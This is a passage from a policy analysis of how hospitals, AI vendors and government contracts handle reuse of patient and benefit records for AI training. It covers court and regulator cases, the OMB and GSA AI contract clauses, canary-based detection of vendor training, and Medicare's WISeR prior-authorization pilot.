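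In a representative claim, one person sues for a whole group, and everyone in the group must have "the same interest". Both sides in *Prismall v Google* accepted that this meant each of the 1.6 million patients needed a realistic chance of winning, so the judges had to consider the patient with the weakest case. The Court of Appeal gave the example of someone who goes to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learns that it is only bruised, receives a painkiller and then publishes all of this. That patient could not reasonably expect the same facts to stay private in the medical record. Since the group might include such people, the claim failed for everyone. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

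The Court of Appeal stressed that it had not decided whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that some claims might succeed if they were brought in time. The judges also disliked Google's reliance on press interviews with two patients, including one in which Prismall encouraged football fans to become organ donors. The judges remarked that Google had used large amounts of patient data "for its own commercial purposes" without patients' knowledge or consent. But the court had heard no witnesses on this, and the remark does not establish that Google trained a model on the records or used them in another product. The judgment confirms that the contract entitled the companies to use the data for more than patient care.

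Together, the rulings make it very hard for a British hospital to describe product testing as treatment, and for patients to sue as a group when it does. They leave open whether a company may train its own models on records it holds for a hospital.

### Ascension and Project Nightingale

Two years after the ICO's ruling, Google faced a similar dispute in America. Ascension, one of the country's largest non-profit hospital groups, had been working with Google since 2018 on what became known as Project Nightingale. The Wall Street Journal revealed the project in November 2019. Engadget's *Google's patient data project 'Nightingale' is under investigation* (2019) repeats the newspaper's report that Google had access to the names, birth dates, diagnoses, laboratory results and hospital records of tens of millions of patients. Ascension had reportedly told neither the patients nor their doctors.

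Part of the work was ordinary computing, with Ascension moving its data warehouse to Google's cloud and its staff to Google's office software, according to NetSec.news' *Google's Response to Senators Questions About Ascension Partnership Deemed Incomplete*. Google was also applying machine learning to the records, with the stated aim of improving the quality and safety of care. The Wall Street Journal reported a larger ambition to build software that would read scans and predict the results and risks of particular procedures and medicines.

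Both companies said that they had signed a business associate agreement. HIPAA does not require a hospital to ask its patients before hiring a business associate, so the secrecy that shocked people was probably lawful. Critics also feared that Google would use the records for its own ends, such as by combining them with data from its consumer products. Merrill Foto News' *"Project Nightingale" now facing federal inquiry* quotes Google's assurance that it could use the records only for "providing these services we're offering under the agreement" and would not combine the two. No evidence has emerged that Google broke this promise.

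The assurance is less complete than it looks, because its effect depends on how the agreement defined the services. If Google built a prediction tool for Ascension alone, the work would fit within Ascension's health care operations. If Google also meant to sell the tool to other hospitals, the work would fall under the unresolved dispute over whether a business associate may use one client's records to improve a product shared with other clients.

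An official inquiry could have answered this. The Office for Civil Rights at HHS opened one the day after Google published its assurance, and told The Independent (*Project Nightingale*) that it wanted to learn more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records". The HIPAA Journal's *House Committee Leaders Request Answers from Google and Ascension on Project Nightingale* reported that leaders of a House of Representatives committee had sent questions to Google and Ascension. A group of senators also wrote to Google and considered its reply incomplete.

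HHS does not appear to have published any result in the seven years since. In July 2021 the journalist Todd Feathers filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the department's questions to the companies and their answers. *Project Nightingale investigation documents* (Feathers, 2021), the log of that request, ends with the status "In Process". The affair settled no legal question, and a vendor cannot cite it as official approval of what Google did, because an investigation that ends without a published finding may have ended for many reasons.

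### Dinerstein v. Google

The University of Chicago, by contrast, removed patients' names before it shared anything. In 2017 it began a research partnership with Google to build models that would predict medical events and help reduce hospital readmissions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Dinerstein v. Google*, the university gave Google the records of every adult its hospital had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. The declared purpose of the transfer was therefore to train AI models, and nobody disputed that it took place.

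Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued the university and Google on behalf of the patients. He pointed out in his complaint that the records still included the dates of treatment and the text of clinicians' notes. Safe Harbor does not allow exact dates. Google also holds location data from many people's phones, so it might be able to work out who had been at the hospital on the dates in a given record. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) describes the risk of combining the records with Google's other data as part of the allegations. But Dinerstein did not allege that Google had identified him or tried to.

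He also accused the university of selling the records. Google had paid no money for them, but it had given the university a licence to use the resulting models. If a licence counts as payment, many partnerships between hospitals and AI companies could amount to sales, which HIPAA forbids without the patient's permission.

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so Dinerstein relied on Illinois law. He claimed, among other things, that the university had broken its written promises of confidentiality and that both organisations had profited unfairly from his records. The district court dismissed the case in 2020. It held that he lacked standing to bring one of his claims and that the others were legally inadequate, according to Mondaq (2020). *Standing* is the right to bring a case, and in an American federal court it requires a real injury. The contract claim failed because Dinerstein had not adequately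 alleged that the transfer caused him any economic damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2020).

The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal in July 2023 on the more basic ground that Dinerstein had no standing for any of his claims, since he had not shown that the transfer of anonymised records had harmed him. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) records the result as "affirmed as modified", because the university and Google still won, but on different reasoning.

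Critics of the new reasoning include Crisham (2023), whose *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?* likens the doctrine to the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. Dinerstein said that the university had broken a promise to him, and courts have long allowed people to sue over broken contracts without proving a further loss. The objection has force in cases about data because a hospital's promise of confidentiality is worth little if patients can enforce it only after someone has misused their records, which they will rarely find out about.

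Under Dinerstein, someone whose de-identified record went into a training set can sue in federal court only if they show actual harm or a serious risk of it, at least in the three states that the Chicago appeals court covers. The case did not decide whether the university had de-identified the records properly or whether a licence to use a model counts as payment for data. It does not give universities or health plans permission to share records.

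### I-MED and Harrison.ai

An Australian case came much closer to settling whether a company may train a commercial product on de-identified records. I-MED is the country's largest network of radiology clinics, with 250 sites and more than six million procedures a year. In 2019 it formed a joint venture, Annalise.ai, with the AI company Harrison.ai, which now fully owns the venture. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai nearly 30 million imaging studies (complete sessions, each of which may contain several images) and a similar number of radiologists' reports.

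Each report pairs an expert's conclusion with the images behind it, much as a decision record pairs a case with an official's ruling. Annalise.ai used the material to build commercial software. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* describes Annalise.ai's first product, which checks a chest X-ray for signs of disease in under ten seconds.

In September 2024, the news site Crikey reported no public sign that I-MED's patients had agreed to the use of their data to train an Australian startup's AI, according to Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI*. The Attorney-General and the Greens expressed concern. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) started asking questions the next day. OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025, confirms that I-MED had neither told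 the patients nor asked for their consent.

Australia's version of purpose limitation lets an organisation reuse health information without consent only in limited circumstances, such as when the new purpose is directly related to the original one and the patient would reasonably expect it. I-MED argued that this rule did not apply because the scans were no longer personal information. The Commissioner agreed, and so never had to decide whether training a commercial product met the standard for reuse without consent.

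Before sending the data, I-MED replaced names, addresses and patient numbers with codes, shifted dates randomly within a set number of years, and grouped unusual patients into large categories. It also blacked out any writing at or near the edge of an image, where scanners often print the patient's details. The contract barred Annalise.ai from identifying patients or passing the data on. OAIC staff examined samples and found nothing that identified anyone.

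Annalise.ai found a very small number of cases in which personal details remained in the data. It reported them to I-MED, and the material was deleted or cleaned. The Commissioner considered these incidents minor. There was still some risk that someone could identify a patient from the rest, but she judged it low enough.

The regulator closed the matter without action, and a November briefing, OAIC (2025), gives the same position. But these were preliminary inquiries, which come before a formal investigation, and the regulator said that the report was not an endorsement and that it could still investigate. The inquiries also focused on the data that I-MED sent, so they did not establish whether the finished models could reveal anything about a patient. Within those limits, it is fairly clear that an Australian organisation that carefully de-identifies health records may let a company train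 a commercial product on them without telling the patients.

An agency would find it harder to apply I-MED's method to benefit claims, because an appeal letter may describe someone's job, family and home town, while a radiologist's report is short and mostly about the image.

### NHS England and Foresight

The most recent dispute concerns an AI model called Foresight. In 2020 NHS England's predecessor began to collect coded information on nearly everyone in England from family doctors (GPs), for planning and research on Covid-19. Researchers from University College London and King's College London later combined this with hospital and vaccination records to train Foresight on data about some 57 million people. No company seems to have received the records.

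Foresight predicts the next event in a medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a text. Ball (2025) reported in The Observer, in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, that the researchers adapted it from Llama 2, a model that Meta lets others download. They trained Foresight inside a secure computer system that NHS England controls.

The stated purpose of Foresight varied between documents. An announcement that NIHR Maudsley BRC published on 7 May 2025 under the title *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* presented it as a general model that could predict heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses. The announcement mentioned Covid mainly in listing vaccination rates as a source of data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* ties the predictions to health "following the COVID-19 pandemic".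 Almost any research on health since 2020 could fit that phrase, so it hardly limits how the records can be used.

The doctors objected to this change of purpose. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records and had supplied them for work on Covid. The Royal College of GPs and the British Medical Association said they had not known about the AI training, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*. Their joint committee on technology questioned whether the training was lawful. In a 4 June statement, RCGP (2025) said the committee wanted NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused the project that month.

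A complaint to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential describes how the Foresight project was approved. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) describes a 2020 umbrella permission for research on Covid and heart disease, under which Health Data Research UK, a charity, approved individual projects through its own board. medConfidential alleges that Foresight, which started in 2023, therefore never went before NHS England's independent advisers or the panel that represents GPs. The group opposes the project and its complaint is not a finding, but it cites NHS England's published minutes on some points. The minutes record that NHS England ended this approval route in June 2025 and that its advisers then declined to support most of the pending projects that the charity had already approved.

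The complaint also disputes the claim that the data were anonymous. According to medConfidential, NHS England replaces names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code but leaves everything else unchanged, including the dates of medical events. The dates on which a mother of three gave birth would probably single her out, and anyone who knew them could then read the rest of her history. I-MED had shifted its dates at random, which makes such matching much harder. The English records were probably still personal data, in which case the purpose-limitation rules applied to them in full.

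NHS England's page on Foresight still described the project as "currently paused" in July 2026. The ICO has not published a ruling. In September 2025 it answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the model, but withheld part of the correspondence (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

Meanwhile, the Health Secretary issued directions in February 2026 that allow NHS England to share the same GP records with approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) explains that this required a new legal notice to GP practices, even though NHS England already held the data. The directions would not cover Foresight, because the 57 million people in its training data did not give such consent. They do show that officials now treat a new purpose for the Covid records as needing its own legal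 authority.

### Purpose, notice and public trust

The central problem in both the Royal Free and Foresight cases was the purpose for which patient data was used. The Royal Free treated patients' implied consent to treatment as covering the testing of an app, and Foresight's researchers relied on a permission for Covid research to build a general model. Only the Royal Free case led to a finding that someone had broken the law. Foresight is still the more useful case for public agencies because it raised few of the usual concerns about vendors. University researchers trained the model and the records stayed on NHS England's system, but the project stopped anyway because doctors had supplied the data for a different purpose.

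In every dispute, an organisation failed to inform patients, but a regulator treated this as unlawful only at the Royal Free. I-MED avoided the duty to inform them by de-identifying the scans. A contract let Ascension share named records with Google without asking anyone. Dinerstein's complaint about broken promises never went to trial. Whether patients have a right to know can therefore depend on how an organisation prepares the data and which country it is in, and neither has much to do with how patients feel about the reuse.

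I-MED is the clearest example of a reuse that passed legal scrutiny but still damaged the organisation's standing with the public. Project Nightingale and the Chicago partnership are weaker examples because nobody has either found them unlawful or properly cleared them. The evidence of lost trust in all these cases is indirect, consisting of angry press coverage, letters from politicians and objections from doctors. None of the inquiries measured whether patients behaved differently afterwards.

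When the NHS in England announced a new central collection of GP records for planning and research in 2021, more than a million people opted out of data sharing in a single month, and the government shelved the plan. Their records also became unavailable for many other studies, including ones unrelated to the plan. An agency that allows an unpopular reuse may similarly make it harder for other public bodies to collect data they need.

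In the cases they examined, regulators mostly directed their demands at the organisation that had collected the records. The ICO required changes from the Royal Free, not DeepMind, and the outcome of the Australian inquiry depended on what I-MED had done before it sent the scans. An agency cannot assume that a vendor will take the blame for a reuse that the agency allowed.

None of the five disputes concerned full decision records from an AI system's casework. I-MED's scans and reports come closest, but they record radiologists' ordinary work and contain no AI output for an expert to correct. The side-by-side tests of Streams did compare the software's output with clinicians' judgments, for a few hundred patients. The ICO objected to those tests because the trust had no legal basis for using the patients' records.

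## Contract terms that governments now impose

The Royal Free's first agreement with DeepMind did too little to limit what the company could do with patients' records. A stricter contract can also cover information that privacy law usually doesn't because it identifies nobody, such as a properly de-identified copy of Dana's file, the decision threshold of 0.80, or the number of refusals Medicare's software drafted last week. It can also stop a vendor from exploiting what it learns about how an agency works, which may be sensitive even if it doesn't involve patients.

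Contracts also bind the vendor directly, whereas the Privacy Act places most of its duties on the agency. A patient who complains under HIPAA has to wait for HHS to act, but an agency with a clear contract term can end the deal or sue the vendor without first proving that anyone in the data was identifiable. But Dana did not sign the contract and generally cannot enforce it, and the agency can waive the term that protects Dana's file.

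An agency that doesn't negotiate its own terms is bound by the vendor's. According to the law firm Jones Walker, most user agreements for AI products are written on the assumption that the provider may do what the American government now wants to forbid, including training on customers' data. Vendors can also change their terms after the sale. *Privacy report warns of risks from changing cloud and AI contract terms* (Dino, 2026) describes Canadian research that warned Ontario's public institutions about this.

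### The White House memo of April 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued its rules on buying AI in memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memo directs agencies to make sure that their contracts "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public agency data, or the results that the system produces from that data, "to further train publicly or commercially available AI algorithms" without the agency's explicit consent. A vendor therefore can't start such training once the contract expires. Under the memo, vendors should also collect and keep agency data only when the purposes of the contract reasonably require it.

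The rules apply to contracts that agencies advertised on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo. They also apply when an agency uses an option to renew or extend an older contract after that date. A five-year contract from 2023 with yearly options should therefore have come under the memo by now.

The memo's definition of AI covers simple scoring models as well as chatbots, but the memo excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it. To decide whether a product qualifies, an agency considers whether it is widely sold to the public and whether it has substantial uses that don't involve AI. An ordinary word processor that corrects spelling is probably exempt, but one that people buy mainly for its AI features probably isn't. If a Medicare nurse drafts a letter about Dana in the ordinary word processor, the memo doesn't prevent the software company from training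 on the text, although HIPAA might.

Vought also left out intelligence agencies, national security systems, and AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work for the government.

Of the four uses of operational data, the memo clearly allows running and repairing Medicare's system and fine-tuning a copy of the model that only Medicare uses. It clearly forbids using Medicare's records to fine-tune a model that the vendor also sells to state health plans. It is less clear about whether the vendor may use the records to train a new product from scratch. The vendor's lawyers could argue that this is not "further" training, or that a model still in development is not commercially available. Those arguments look weak given the purpose of the ban, but a careful contract would rule them out.

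The ban covers only training, so a vendor might keep Dana's appeal in a test set, or use it to adjust the decision threshold, without violating the ban's wording. The memo also sets no standard for consent, so an official could agree to the training in one sentence, without telling patients, publishing the decision or getting anything in return.

The memo is also weak because it binds agencies, not vendors. Agencies must include "appropriate terms" on government data, but the training ban is only something their procedures "should" address. If a purchasing officer leaves the ban out, a vendor that trains on the data violates neither the memo nor the contract.

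### From the first draft to the October clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 turns this policy into standard contract language. GSA first released it for comment in March 2026, alongside an update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The March draft covered all types of AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, it would have let vendors use government data only to perform the contract and provide any support it required, unless the contracting officer expressly authorised another use. It specifically prohibited using the data to train a large language model (LLM) or for advertising.

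GSA had planned to close comments after two weeks (JD Supra, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*), but extended the period to early April after vendors objected. On 17 June it published a second draft, which applied only to LLMs, in the Federal Register (GSA, 2026). PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts, summarises this draft as prohibiting the use of government data "for model training or commercial purposes", with exceptions for embedded commercial products and incidental LLM features.

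At the end of September, GSA issued the final clause in memo RGO-2026-01 as a *class deviation*, a departure from its ordinary purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that purchasing officers could use the clause immediately. It became mandatory for new GSA contracts on 19 October.

Will's list of GSA's main changes to the June draft includes no relaxation of the ban on training. Other parts of the final clause are also consistent with a ban. Companies that provide hosting, support or maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, and training a prediction tool for private insurers isn't necessary for reviewing Medicare's cases. The vendor must also delete any weights it fine-tuned for the government when the contract ends.

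Some prohibitions in the drafts may still not have survived. A ban on "commercial purposes" would cover test sets, thresholds and market research, whereas a ban on training might not. GSA has said that it doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions, so an agency should check the permitted and prohibited uses in the contract it signs rather than rely on summaries of the June draft. If the final contract prohibits fewer uses, the agency can add the missing prohibitions itself.

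### Industry's objections and GSA's changes

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Many were about matters other than data, such as a requirement for politically neutral models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

Companies' main complaint about the data duties was that GSA had imposed them on the wrong firms. The June draft required a contractor to pass the terms on to every company in the LLM's supply chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download will never see the government's data and has no reason to agree to the terms. PSC (2026), a group that represents government contractors, called the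 requirement to pass terms on to such developers unworkable.

Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. The final clause covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. The change is sensible for limiting training on that data, because a company that never receives it cannot train on it.

GSA accepted less of what BSA, a software industry group, requested. BSA wanted the clause to apply only to LLM developers and to exclude document retrieval and knowledge bases. The final text protects a vendor's own knowledge base as the vendor's property, but the vendor must delete any *indexes* (searchable catalogues) and *embeddings* (numerical summaries of text used to search by meaning) that it made from government data. A vendor therefore can't keep Dana's decision in a searchable library, even if it never trained a model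 on that decision.

Jones Walker argues that contractors that resell another company's model would be liable for breaches they do not fully control. GSA eased the burden on these contractors somewhat. A contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. If the government ends the contract for cause, what the contractor owes for removing the system is capped at 25% of the affected order's value. But the contractor remains responsible for applying the clause.

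The clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept with a click, but it does not change the contractor's separate agreement with the company that supplies the model. A small reseller therefore has to persuade a much larger AI company to accept matching terms, and may get little more than a signed assurance.

Reactions to the final clause were fairly positive. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calls it a significant improvement that better protects government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still thinks parts of it could discourage firms from selling to the government.

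### Which records a vendor may still learn from

The clause protects *Government Data*, which GSA divides into inputs and outputs. Under the June definitions, quoted by Alston & Bird, *Data Inputs* are everything the government submits to the LLM, and *Data Outputs* are everything the LLM generates in performing the contract.

The final clause no longer counts "technical system-level generated information" or the vendor's *Background Data* as outputs, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Background Data are reference works, knowledge bases and other intellectual property that predate the contract or that the vendor developed independently of it. Without this exception, a vendor that put its own medical dictionary into the system could lose control of the dictionary whenever the software quoted an entry. The exception should not cover a model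 that the vendor improved with Medicare's records, because the vendor did not develop that improvement independently.

The exception for technical information could have been a large loophole, since vendors might describe almost any log as technical. GSA responded by defining *Government Usage Context*. A record falls within the definition if it exists because the government used the LLM and it either shows how the government works or reasonably supports a material inference about the government's non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. The definition also covers groups of records that reveal something only when combined. Will reports that the definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed in July. Tillipman said the new wording "helps clarify the line" between protecting sensitive information and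 letting vendors maintain a good product.

Suppose Medicare had bought the software that drafted Dana's refusal through GSA. The definitions would probably apply as follows.

| Record | Probable category | Could the vendor use it to improve a shared product? |
|---|---|---|
| The physiotherapist's receipts that Dana sent | Data Input | Not without consent |
| The draft refusal | Data Output | Not without consent |
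| The nurse's correction, typed into the system | Data Input | Not without consent |
| A medical dictionary the vendor wrote in 2022 | Background Data | Yes |
| The seconds the software took to write the draft | Technical information | Yes, in most cases |
| Weekly counts of refusals for each treatment | Government Usage Context | Not without consent |
| A note that the software misreads rotated scans | Probably technical information | Probably |

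The last row is the most useful to vendors. An engineer who reads Dana's log can learn that rotated scans cause errors and fix the problem for every customer, as long as the note describes the software and contains nothing about Dana or Medicare. A note that nurses overrule 40% of refusals for nerve stimulators would not meet that condition, because it describes Medicare's work.

The threshold of 0.80 is harder to classify, because the vendor calculated it from appeal results that show how often Medicare's nurses and appeal officers disagree. A court could reasonably decide that the vendor may not use the results for this purpose, even if the vendor could publish the number. The word "material" will also cause disputes over which inferences matter. A contract can avoid some of these arguments by listing the logs the vendor may keep.

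### Systems and buyers the clause does not reach

Many systems that help decide public benefits are not LLMs. Suppose a language model drafts Medicare's refusals and a separate statistical model scores each case. The clause covers Dana's documents because Medicare submits them to the language model. It may not cover the appeal results if the vendor uses them only to adjust the scoring model, since they never pass through an LLM. The March draft would have covered both models. M-25-22 still applies to the scoring model, so the agency should write a matching term for that model.

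The clause also does not apply to a contractor's internal tools unless the government uses them or the contracting officer identifies them for inclusion. M-25-22 has a similar exception for AI that the contractor chose to use. GSA had a practical reason for its exception, because almost every supplier now uses AI somewhere in its business and the government can't supervise all of it. But if Medicare hires a company to review cases by hand, and the reviewers paste Dana's file into the company's own chatbot to get a summary, the chatbot receives the same medical records as a system that Medicare buys. HIPAA would still restrict the company's use of the file, but neither set of AI rules would protect a de-identified copy.

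GSA extended the clause to expressly include document and productivity tools with LLM features if the LLM is a material feature of the product and handles government data. This is stricter than M-25-22, which exempts common commercial products. An office assistant that writes summaries could therefore fall under the clause even if the memo does not apply to it.

The clause doesn't apply automatically to older contracts. Contracting officers can choose to add it, but a vendor that set its prices expecting to reuse government data is likely to ask for something in return. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, which should extend it to many existing suppliers as they accept the updated terms.

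The clause comes from GSA's purchasing regulation, so a federal department that runs a separate procurement does not have to use it. The M-25-22 memo covers most of those departments but leaves the wording to them. Medicare's AI pilot uses participation agreements with companies, so purchasing rules may not apply to it at all. Neither the memo nor the clause covers state agencies, so Nevada would need to negotiate its own terms to stop Google from training on its unemployment appeals.

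### How an agency could detect a breach

Medicare would see few signs if a vendor secretly trained a model on its records. The vendor could copy the data inside its own network, and the improved product might go to customers who don't know what data it was trained on.

The clause relies first on the vendor's honesty. Wiley explains that a contractor must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours and must be able to show that it has complied, using documents and statements from subcontractors. These requirements work well for accidents, such as an engineer using the wrong folder, but a company that breaks the rule deliberately is unlikely to report itself.

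Some of the clause's other terms give the agency evidence of its own. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes an audit trail that records, among other things, which documents the system retrieved and when human reviewers had access. If the trail shows that forty of the vendor's engineers opened Medicare's cases in a week when there was no fault to repair, Medicare should ask why. But the vendor has to supply only the information its system records, and a log of the live service might not show that someone had copied a backup into a training set.

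The government may also run its own automated tests on the system while its staff use it. These tests can reveal that the model has changed, but they examine only Medicare's system, and evidence of a breach would be in the vendor's other products.

To look for it there, an agency can plant *canaries*, which are invented records that nobody would write by chance. Carlini and colleagues developed a version of this technique in 2019 to measure how much language models memorize. Medicare might create a fictitious patient who hurt her back falling from a windmill while training a falcon, choosing the details at random from N equally plausible combinations. After the vendor releases its next commercial model, a tester measures how likely the model considers each combination. If the planted one ranks k-th, the probability of it ranking that high by luck is

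p = k / N

With a million combinations, a first-place ranking would be very strong evidence that the model had learned from the file. The agency should tell its reviewers about the fictitious patients and exclude these patients from its statistics.

A failed search proves little. Models often don't memorize a passage that appears only once in their training data, and the vendor might have filtered out odd cases or trained on paraphrases. Many commercial products also don't show the probabilities that the tester needs, so the tester can only prompt the model with part of the story and see whether it supplies the rest. Canaries can't reveal that a vendor used Medicare's cases as a test set or to choose a threshold, because neither use trains a model on the text.

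An agency could look for signs that a vendor's commercial product was trained on its Medicare cases by comparing the product's performance on old cases and new ones. Much better performance on the old cases could suggest that it was. But entering real patients' files into a commercial product would disclose them to the vendor, so the test should use invented cases or run inside a system that the agency controls. M-25-22 provides a partial basis for such testing, since it requires agencies to use their own test data for independent evaluations and recommends preventing the vendor from accessing those data.

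The best evidence of whether a vendor trained on an agency's data is the vendor's list of the data used in each training run. Few outsiders can demand to see one, and vendors regard such lists as trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the duty to supply documents. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent auditor search the list for the agency's data without telling the agency what else is on it.

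When the contract ends, the vendor must document that it has deleted the government's data and anything it custom-built from them, including copies and backups. Zava recommends agreeing on the format of this record before signing, so that it covers fine-tuned weights, embeddings, indexes and caches as well as uploaded files. A detailed record makes it easier to spot careless omissions and to prove later that a vendor lied. It does not show that the vendor never trained a different model on the data, and removing what a model has learned is unreliable.

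Employees may be the most likely people to expose a breach. Under the False Claims Act, a company that seeks payment from the federal government while knowingly concealing a serious breach of contract can owe three times the government's loss. A person who reports the fraud by suing on the government's behalf usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The law fits this situation imperfectly because, if the vendor reviewed Medicare's cases competently and also trained on them, Medicare would have to show what the misuse cost it.

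### Model clauses in Europe, Australia and American cities

Public authorities in the European Union can attach model clauses to their AI contracts, but the EU has no mandatory clause equivalent to GSA's. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes the model clauses and updated them in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The full version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter one is for other systems. The clauses grew out of terms that Amsterdam wrote for buying algorithms. They aren't limited to language models, so they suit the scoring software that GSA's clause doesn't cover.

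Under the European clauses, data sets that the authority supplies count as the authority's own, as do data that the parties create during the contract and versions that the vendor has labelled or cleaned. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the vendor may use this data only to perform the contract. This wording is simpler than GSA's and in some ways broader. It limits the purpose of any use, so it covers test sets and thresholds without listing them, but it is less specific about usage logs, which GSA defines in detail. An authority can delete the restriction or leave out the clauses, although the GDPR would still apply to any personal data.

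Australia's model clauses come from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology purchases. They are also optional. Their main advantage over GSA's clause is that they have separate terms for buying an AI system and for hiring a supplier that uses AI while providing some other service. For example, an Australian agency can require a firm that reviews cases by hand to disclose the chatbot its staff use for summaries. The supplier might refuse to sign or not know which of its staff use such tools, but the agency will at least have asked before handing over the files.

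American cities have less bargaining power than either government. In 2023 San José started the GovAI Coalition, through which hundreds of state and local agencies now share contract templates. A small city can attach the coalition's standard vendor agreement to a purchase and ask the seller to complete a fact sheet about its system. The sheet covers training data, which helps the city find out whether the system was trained on another agency's cases. Each city still decides what to sign, and a vendor that sells mostly to large companies may not change its terms for a town that wants twenty licences. But the vendor has a stronger reason to accept a term if hundreds of agencies ask for it.

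## A test case: Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot

In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot in which private companies use AI to review requests for treatments such as Dana's nerve stimulator. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers patients in Medicare's fee-for-service plan in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that runs Medicare, started with 13 services that it considers prone to waste or fraud, including nerve stimulators, steroid injections for pain and some knee operations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites an estimate that the pilot could affect up to 6.4 million people.

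CMS assigned one vendor to each state. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the vendors as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Virtix works in Washington, Innovaccer in Ohio and Genzeon in New Jersey.

All six had to show that they already did similar work for others. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) sought companies with experience managing prior authorization for other payers, such as Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternatives to fee-for-service Medicare. CMS also favoured treatments for which other payers already required prior authorization. A vendor that learned from Dana's case what evidence justifies a stimulator would therefore have other customers who could use the lesson immediately.

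### From the doctor's request to the appeal

Dana's surgeon can send the request directly to the vendor or through the Medicare Administrative Contractor, the private company that processes Medicare's claims in the region. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the vendor's review. The vendor confirms that Dana is a Medicare patient and that the pilot covers the treatment. Its software and clinicians then compare Dana's medical records with Medicare's published coverage rules. The software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review any request before the vendor refuses it. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

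A refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation", must come with a detailed explanation. Dana's surgeon can add the physiotherapist's receipts and ask again, as many times as necessary, and can request a conversation with a clinician who knows the specialty. Before filing a formal appeal, the surgeon would have to operate without approval, submit a claim and wait for the claims contractor to deny it. Few surgeons will want to take that risk with an expensive device, so the pilot will probably produce many more repeat requests than appeals.

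Doctors can also skip prior authorization and treat the patient first. The contractor then holds the claim while the vendor requests the medical records and decides whether Medicare should pay.

By the end, the vendor may hold Dana's medical records, the software's assessment, the clinician's decision, the refusal letter and the second request. Even without an appeal, the two requests make a useful decision record, because they show which missing document, once supplied, turned the refusal into an approval. CMS also requires vendors to keep the documents that support their decisions in case of an appeal. A vendor can usually tell when a patient has won an appeal, because CMS takes back the payment for that case.

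Vendors also receive records from doctors who no longer need to request prior authorization. Since July 2026, vendors have been able to exempt doctors who submitted at least ten requests in an assessment period and had at least 90% of them approved. The claims contractors still send the vendors these doctors' relevant claims every month so the vendors can check whether the exemption should continue.

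### A quarter of the spending avoided

A vendor earns nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that qualifies for payment, CMS pays

P = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × q

Here B is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the area for care that included the treatment. The discount d is the share of claims for the treatment that the contractors already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since Medicare was already making those savings without the pilot. The multiplier q depends on the vendor's quality score, which reflects the accuracy and speed of the vendor's decisions. The multiplier is 1 for a score of at least 85%, 0.95 for a score from 60% to 84%, and 0.9 for anything lower.

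Suppose Medicare has been paying an average of $20,000 for Dana's operation, and the contractors used to deny 3% of claims. The vendor earns $4,850 for refusing Dana's request, or $4,365 if it has the worst possible quality score. (When EFF announced its lawsuit over the pilot in March, EFF put the vendors' share at up to 20%, but the guide of May 2026 sets it at 25%.)

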